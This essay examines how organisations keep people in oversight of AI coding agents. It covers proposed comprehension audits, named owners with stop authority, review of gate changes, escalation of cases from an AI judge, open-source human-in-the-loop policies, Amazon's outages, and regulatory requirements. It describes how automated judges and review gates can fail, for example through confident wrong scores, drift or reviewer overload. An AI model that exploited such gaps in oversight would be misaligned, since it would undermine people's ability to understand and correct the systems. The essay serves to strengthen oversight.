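Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose testing understanding directly, through *comprehension audits*. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of work to find out whether they understand it. They propose the audits for companies developing the most advanced AI models, where agents now write most of the code.

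An audit examines a *contribution*, such as a new dataset or a finished experiment, which may consist of hundreds of pull requests or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did. The company proposes who will attend, and the auditors can require anyone else who played a material part to attend. No single person has to know everything, but for each important question at least one person must have an adequate answer.

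| Required depth | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Thorough understanding | design, how the code behaves, and why the team made its decisions |
| Good familiarity | the main findings and the analysis of results |
| No more than is usual in the field | what happens inside an AI model and why it behaves as it does |

The auditors have a fixed budget. They may select work because it is important or new, or because a drop in comments suggests that nobody is reading it. They also select some at random to track trends. If teams could not explain a quarter of their contributions, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such contribution (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If they could not explain 5%, it would take 90 audits for the same chance.

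The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice that lasts up to about 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to produce answers. The auditors also compare the answers with documents from when the team approved the work, to test whether the team understood it then.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional case drafted by a language model. A team's program tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the one with the highest score. The team explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens if a test run stops early, and the team's leader says that the program leaves the run out of the ranking. In fact, the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, even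 though people reviewed every pull request and all the tests passed.

In a second fictional case, an engineer reran a test after an odd result, reported only the second run and couldn't justify leaving out the first. The team passes because the engineer could explain what they had done and which questions remained open. A pass therefore means that people understand the work, which may still be wrong.

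After a failure, the company must pause all releases that depend on the contribution, including internal ones, until the team has closed the gap and the auditors have verified the fix. If failures repeat, or one occurs in a critical system, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and must roll back affected releases and add safeguards. If the gap is in a less important area, the team receives a conditional pass with a deadline. Teams can appeal, and the company may not discipline anyone for their answers.

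A pilot would need at least 22 audits to have a 90% chance of finding a failure if the true failure rate were 10%. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that this would take two external auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours (about 45 per audit), plus about 150 hours from the company's staff. The estimate excludes the time staff would spend onboarding the auditors and giving them access to internal systems.

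The audits were only a proposal when Bodkin and colleagues described them in October 2026. Nobody had shown that two auditors would give the same team the same grade. The pilot would test this, but not whether teams that pass have fewer defects. They also concede that if the pilot found few gaps in understanding, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at detecting ignorance.

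### Objections to the audits

At the lowest of the three tiers, contributors need to understand what they built and decided, but not the inner workings of the model. Nobody can fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does, so an audit that required this would fail everyone.

Another worry is that people will cram. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and only a follow-up question revealed the fictional team's mistake. But the proposal doesn't specify how much notice people get, and a capable engineer could learn a lot in a week.

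Auditors may also go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer external audits in which the company doesn't choose the auditor. This is a weak solution for now. They acknowledge that few organisations have the expertise, and that these mostly depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation. Competition could also push companies to weaken the audits, and the strongest remedy Bodkin and colleagues offer is an external mandate, which doesn't exist yet.

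The audits could also turn engineers into scapegoats. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where a person takes the blame for a system they could not control. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the whole team is responsible and that nobody faces punishment. This should help, but a failed audit can hold up a release, and a rule against formal discipline won't stop colleagues from resenting whoever gave the wrong answer.

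The most basic objection is that people may not need to understand the work if AI reviewers can check it. Monperrus makes a similar case for routine code. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate, so developers should make sure people still understand the work until someone does. That standard is reasonable for companies that use AI to build more powerful AI, where a flaw may be very hard to undo. It is harder to justify for a pipeline that corrects typos in documentation, and Bodkin and colleagues don't propose 45-hour audits for such cases.

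A smaller team could borrow the idea with much less effort. Once a month, it could pick a merged update at random and ask the person responsible to explain, without AI help, what the update does, what depends on it and how to undo it. If nobody can, the team has found a part of the system it would struggle to repair in an emergency.

### Fewer decisions for people to make

Other arrangements ask people to make fewer decisions, so that they have time to make each one properly.

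| Arrangement | What the person does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each automated source | answers for one agent's or script's updates and can switch it off | the owner has too many sources to follow |
| Human approval of changes to the gate | reads changes to tests, the judge's prompt, the pass mark and merge rules | the gate stays the same but new kinds of defect get past it |
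| Escalation of uncertain cases | reads updates that the gate can't classify | the judge is confident and wrong |
| Human approval of every update | reads everything | reviewers stop reading as the volume grows |

A named owner is the most useful of these for stopping a pipeline, because everyone knows whom to call. The owner needs permission to pause the source without asking a manager, and should practise doing it. They also need to understand what they are pausing. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who said that on some days everything breaks and they don't understand why. Someone in that position can stop the pipeline but may not know when to stop it or when it is safe to restart.

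Changes to the gate are worth a person's careful review before approval, because one change to the pass mark may affect thousands of updates. But drift can make a judge less effective without anyone editing it, which leaves no change to review. Whoever approves gate changes should therefore also see the results of sampling audits and tests with planted defects.

Escalation saves the most time, and some companies already run much of their work this way. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, described the company as being at a stage where people step in only for exceptions. But a judge can be confidently wrong. Wahi's gave a high score to a service that would crash under load, and a rule that escalated only low or uncertain scores would probably not have sent that service to a person.

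Escalation can also recreate the overload it was meant to prevent. If the gate escalates 10% of 200 daily updates and each takes 15 minutes to read, reviewers spend a total of five hours a day reading them. If the share rises to 30%, they spend 15 hours. The team should limit how many cases each reviewer gets per day and leave the rest unmerged until someone can review them.

### Projects that require a person

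Some open-source projects require a person to stay involved in every change. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for turning source code into runnable programs, adopted a "human in the loop" policy after a rise in poor AI-assisted contributions during 2025. Phoronix's *LLVM Adopts "Human In The Loop" Policy For AI/Tool-Assisted Contributions* quotes the policy's main rules. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything a model generates before asking anyone else to review it. They are fully accountable for this material, must be able to answer questions about it, and should label contributions that contain a lot of it.

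The game engine Godot is stricter. Hackaday's *Godot’s New Contributing Policy Adds Barriers For AI Slop* reports that it bans autonomous agents, substantial AI-generated code and AI-written messages between people, and requires a human to review and approve every pull request before it merges. Hackaday also reports that the graphics project Mesa requires contributors to understand what they submit, Linux requires them to declare their AI tools and take responsibility for them, and the operating system NetBSD treats AI-generated code as tainted, partly because of licensing concerns.

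These projects are mainly protecting their reviewers, many of them volunteers, from reading code that its sender hasn't read. Their rules are therefore not evidence that human review catches more defects than a judge would. The rules also depend on honesty, since a project can't see whether a contributor read the code. LLVM's requirement that contributors answer questions is the easiest to enforce, because a reviewer can ask a question and assess the answer, much as in a very small comprehension audit.

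A company could adopt the same rule for its agents by treating the person who starts an agent as the author of its changes for all purposes. This suits a pipeline where a developer starts each task, but where a timer starts hundreds of tasks overnight, the nearest equivalent is a named owner.

### What Amazon did after its outages

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that, after a series of outages on its shopping site, Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated this as fact. Amazon publicly denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives both the newspaper's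 report and the denial.

Amazon does seem to have tightened some checks. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day programme covering about 335 important systems. Extra checks on those systems would be consistent with Amazon's denial if they applied to every change, AI-assisted or not. The public accounts don't make clear whether the checks included a senior engineer's approval.

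The outage that did involve an AI tool shows how a person in the loop can fail. By Amazon's account, the tool inferred wrong advice from an outdated internal wiki and an engineer followed it. Amazon says its systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have. A second approver might have caught the mistake, but only by checking the advice. Limiting how much of the site one change could affect would have reduced the damage even if nobody had noticed the mistake.

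According to *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026), Amazon's top security engineer has argued that human approval breaks down when people have to give it repeatedly. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company's revised role guidelines emphasise results for customers over how much AI an engineer uses. That may make engineers less tempted to merge more generated code than anyone can follow.

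### What laws and standards require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's capabilities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the article doesn't specify how well overseers must be able to understand the system.

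These duties apply to high-risk systems, and a pipeline that maintains ordinary software doesn't become high-risk just because a model merges its updates. But if a pipeline maintains a high-risk system, frequent unread updates could make it hard for overseers to know what the system can currently do. The duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

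Many software companies also have to satisfy SOC 2, a set of criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants that auditors use to assess how a company protects its customers' data. Phamous and colleagues claim that compliance frameworks require a well-defined process for managing changes but do not specifically require manual peer review. This is correct for the wording of SOC 2. Its criterion on changes, CC8.1, requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve changes, but doesn't mention peer review.

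It also doesn't specify whether a model's approval counts, so the auditor has to decide. Vercel says it stayed compliant throughout, but quotes no auditor. Its best argument is that the classifier now records its reasons every time, whereas 52% of approvals had no documentation when review was mandatory. That makes decisions easier to trace, but a well-documented decision can still be wrong. A company planning to copy Vercel should first ask its own auditor, and should check every other framework that applies to it, such as the Sarbanes–Oxley rules.

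Certification is weak evidence that people understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers a company's management processes but not its staff's understanding. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under it. American bank regulators have detailed guidance on managing the risks of statistical models, but the 2026 revision excludes generative and agentic AI.

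Regulators test people's knowledge in some other fields. In the United States, for example, nuclear reactor operators must pass a licensing examination. An equivalent examination for AI developers would have to leave out many of the questions an examiner would most like to ask, because the behaviour of a large AI model is much less well understood than the physics of a reactor.
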